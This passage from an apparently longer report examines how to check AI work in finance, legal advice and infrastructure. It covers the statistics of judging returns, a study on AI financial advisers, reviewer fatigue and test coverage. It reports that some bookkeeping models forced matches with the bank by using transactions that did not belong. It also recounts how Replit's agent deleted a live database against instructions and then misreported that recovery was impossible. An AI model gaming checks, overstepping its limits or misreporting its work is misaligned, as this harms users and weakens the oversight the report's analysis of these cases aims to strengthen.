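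This does not show that they chose worse advice. The researchers did not limit the length or complexity of what the model and the lawyers wrote, so the model may have won by being clearer, and clarity is useful to a person with a legal problem. The researchers also warn that decisive wording could lead clients to accept false statements.

### Finance: fast sums and slow returns

Accounting has some of the quickest checks in finance. A program can confirm that the two sides of a balance sheet match, that a figure agrees with its source and that the cash in the books equals the cash in the bank.

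A model can pass these checks and still keep bad accounts. In 2025 the software company Penrose had language models keep a real business's books for a year, closing them each month, and compared the results with an accountant's. The strongest models came close in the first months, but their mistakes carried over and built up. When the books did not match the bank's records, some models forced a match by using transactions that did not belong there. Newer models are probably better bookkeepers, but a model rewarded only for matching the bank balance would have the same incentive to cheat.

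Some errors don't affect the balance. Say a company spends $60,000 on repairs, and the model records the money as new equipment whose cost it spreads over five years. Cash falls by $60,000 either way, so the books match the bank balance. But this year's expenses include only $12,000 of the repairs, and profit is $48,000 too high. An auditor who read the invoice would quickly see the mistake. If nobody catches it, investors, lenders and the tax office will work from the wrong profit.

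#### Why returns take so long to judge

The obvious verifiable outcome for investment advice is whether it makes money, but for many years luck affects returns more than skill does. Investors compare the two with the *information ratio*, the average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that extra return (how much it varies from year to year). An adviser who beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

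Averaging over more years reduces the effect of luck, but only with the square root of the number of years. The usual test of whether a result could be chance is the t-statistic:

t = information ratio × √(number of years)

A t-statistic of about 2 is the common threshold for ruling out luck. With a ratio of 0.5, reaching it takes

years = (2 / 0.5)² = 16

| Information ratio | Years to reach t = 2 |
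|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Sixteen years is also optimistic, because it applies to an adviser with exactly average luck. Half of all advisers with this much skill would still be below the threshold by then. Such an adviser would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of passing.

Using daily returns does not speed this up, because each data point has a much smaller average gain relative to its noise, which cancels out the benefit of having more of them. The calculation also assumes that the adviser's skill stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so no model will be around long enough to build up such a record.

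Skill is even harder to establish when the best performer is picked from many. About 2.3% of advisers with no skill will reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck, so among 100 of them there is a 90% chance that at least one does. A developer who tried many versions of a model on past prices and kept the best would probably find one that looked skilled, even if none had any skill. Models' training data also covers past events, so a model tested on old prices may have already learned which companies did well.

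Some financial decisions produce results much faster. A bank that makes 10,000 small loans can learn a lot about defaults within a year or two, because it averages over thousands of borrowers instead of a few years. But it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

#### Can clients tell good advice from bad?

If an investment takes decades to produce returns, user feedback on the advice will arrive long before the returns do. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether this feedback is useful. They asked each participant to play an investor from a short description, such as a cautious person who wants regular income. The participant talked to an AI adviser, first about the investor's needs and then about four stocks, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in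 each.

A financial expert had scored the same stocks by whether they met the investor's three main preferences. The researchers measured how closely each participant's ranking followed the expert's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This comparison shows how well the stocks suited the investor, so the researchers didn't have to wait for returns.

The study compared four advisers in two groups of participants. In the first group, 29 people used both a basic adviser and one that received a summary of the user's needs. In the second, 31 people used two advisers that both received such a summary, one with an extroverted personality and the other with a conscientious one.

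| Adviser | Match with expert's ranking | Willing to use it (1 to 7) | Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.11 | 5.31 | 5.35 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.48 | 5.69 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 4.89 | 5.27 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.46 | 5.58 |

In the first group, participants chose more suitable stocks with the personalised adviser but rated the two advisers nearly the same. Of the seven qualities they rated, only the information provided received clearly different ratings. In the second group, participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser even though they made worse choices with it.

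The study had few participants and only four stocks per investor, so the differences in advice quality are uncertain. The gap between 0.11 and 0.31 was not statistically significant. When the personalised adviser had understood more than half of the investor's preferences, the gap was much larger (0.11 against 0.48) and was significant. Participants still rated the two advisers almost the same, which is stronger evidence that they could not tell good advice from bad.

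When the advisers had misunderstood the client, the match with the expert's ranking dropped to −0.23, which means that people tended to prefer the less suitable stocks. Misunderstandings were common for the investor who liked taking risks. The AI advisers captured only 53% of that investor's preferences, and guessing would have captured about half. A human expert captured 89%.

The advisers ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model even in 2025. A current model would surely make fewer mistakes, but clients would be no better at judging its advice. The participants were also role-playing, with no money at stake. Real investors might pay closer attention, but they would still lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

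#### Checking the decision instead of the result

The expert's ranking in this study suggests a practical alternative, which is for an adviser's firm to check each recommendation when the model makes it. Leebaert (2026), in *Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track*, similarly argues for testing AI decision by decision. The firm can use a program to check the figures and have a person ask the client whether the model recorded their needs correctly. It can also check whether the investment fits what the client asked for. These checks don't show that the investment will do well, but they can catch an unsuitable one before the client loses money.

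Clients bear most of the harm from bad advice, and they may never know the advice was bad. A poor return caused by bad advice looks much the same as one caused by bad luck. An adviser paid by fees or judged on client satisfaction is unaffected until the client complains.

Errors can also spread through markets. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that finance depends on people being able to trust experts whose understanding they can't check themselves. He worries that AI agents may come to understand people much better than people understand them, leaving outsiders unable to verify what the agents are trying to achieve. He suggests dividing markets so that a part run by humans could keep working if the rest failed.

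He calls his proposals speculative and thinks that AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh the risks. His argument is a problem for all three views on the choice of signal. If people can't follow an agent's reasons, they can't sensibly approve its plans or check them independently, and if they reward its profits, they still won't know how it earned them.

### Reviewing work that is usually right

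Most companies plan to deal with AI errors by having a person review the output. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about this plan, because staff stop noticing mistakes when a model is right most of the time.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to explain why human approval can be unreliable. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. An AI agent that keeps asking for permission also causes "approval fatigue", where users stop reading what they approve. Some experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

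Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails.

A better model can improve the final work even if its reviewer becomes less careful. If a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong and an alert reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 2 errors per 100 tasks remain. If a newer model gets only 2% wrong but the reviewer has relaxed and misses 60% of the errors, 1.2 remain. However, the reviewer now removes only 0.8 errors per 100 tasks, down from 8. A bank that had relied on review to stop one kind of disastrous mistake might now have very little protection against it, even though its average error rate had fallen.

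Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could feed back into training, so that models drift towards work that tired users accept. They argue in a position paper that this feedback loop is possible, but they have not measured it.

They suggest adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers, training staff to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at doing the work themselves. A company could also measure attention by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, or reviewers would learn to spot only the planted ones. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer before seeing the model's should make them less swayed by it, much as it helped the LLM judges in Zhou's experiments. However, this takes away much of the time saved by using AI.

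### Infrastructure: errors that testing misses

Engineers who run cloud services often describe the servers, networks and databases they need in a text file, which software then uses to build them. Writing these files seems ideal for verifiable rewards, since a program can check a file's syntax and then try to build the system.

DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark from 2025, gives models 153 realistic requests for infrastructure files and tests whether the results deploy. Claude 3.5 succeeded on the first attempt 30.2% of the time, and Claude 3.7 succeeded 26.8% of the time. Both reached about 98% when they were given the error messages and allowed to try again up to 25 times. But the score for matching what the user wanted was only 25.2%, and the pass rate for security was 8.4%.

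The models are old now, and automatic security checks can be strict about settings that do little harm in practice, but the gap between the scores matters most for the choice of reward. Error messages helped the models a lot in getting a system to start. A storage folder that anyone on the internet can read produces no error message. It works well until someone finds the files, and then the customers whose details were in them suffer the consequences. As with the narrow and weak tests in software benchmarks, a reward for successful deployment would give a model no incentive to avoid this mistake.

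#### An agent with access to live data

Agents now change running systems as well as writing files for people to review. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin described an experiment with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

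An instruction had failed to stop the agent, and its report on the damage was wrong. Both failures are reasons to prefer checks that don't depend on the agent's account. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if the model misunderstands an instruction and the user isn't paying attention.

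This is a single incident, reported mainly by the person it happened to, and we can't infer from it how often agents do this. Estimating that rate is a separate problem.

#### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a company tests an agent on 300 tasks and it never fails. This sounds reassuring. If the agent's true failure rate is p, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing all 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

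To find the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, we ask which p would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 0.01

After 300 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 actions |
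|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Tests can easily miss rare failures. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 actions has a 74% chance of passing a 300-trial test without a single failure. Over 1,000 real actions, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. That would hardly matter for drafting emails, but even one failure could be unacceptable when opening circuit breakers on a power network.

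Training has the same blind spot, because a policy that almost never meets a dangerous situation is almost never rewarded or penalized for how it handles one. A person reviewing the agent's work will also see hundreds of good actions in a row, which encourages the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three hundred trials in mild weather provide little evidence of how a system will perform in a storm, and running the same scenario 300 times may reveal little more than running it once. Engineers can do better by deliberately choosing difficult cases, but they can choose only cases they think of.

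An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, which did not involve a language model, shows how hard that is. According to Amazon's account, two copies of a program that maintained the internet addresses for a major database service interfered with each other. One copy was unusually slow. It had correctly checked at the start that its instructions were newer than the ones in use, but that was no longer true by the time it applied them. A clean-up step then deleted the addresses, and the automatic system could not repair the damage. Many websites and apps failed along with the database. The fault had existed before the outage, but it took an unlucky combination of delays to trigger it.

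#### Power stations and factories

*Operational technology* controls physical equipment in places such as power stations, water plants and factories. A simulator can check many of an AI system's proposals in advance. For example, before anyone switches off a power line for repairs, software can calculate whether the remaining lines would overload, and whether they would if any one of them also failed. The simulator can only test for faults it includes, and it won't reveal that a valve has stuck or that a sensor is sending the wrong temperature.

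In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up ways to test and govern it, keep people involved in oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

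That advice fits the evidence on rare failures, but it relies heavily on human oversight, and an operator who has approved 300 sensible suggestions may not examine the next one closely. Physical safeguards are less exposed to this problem. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of what the control software reports or how convincing its explanation is. Like an extra judge on a panel, though, the valve adds much less protection if it shares a weakness with the controller, such as a faulty sensor.

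Whether a mistake can be undone should also affect the choice of signal. A cloud company can apply a change to 1% of its servers, watch for a few minutes and reverse it if something breaks. Real outcomes are then a good check for faults that show quickly, because the damage is limited. An electricity company can't undo a blackout, and the people who lose power had no part in approving the change that caused it. Actions like these must be checked before they are taken, and a clean record in testing justifies only as much confidence as the number and variety of the tests allow.
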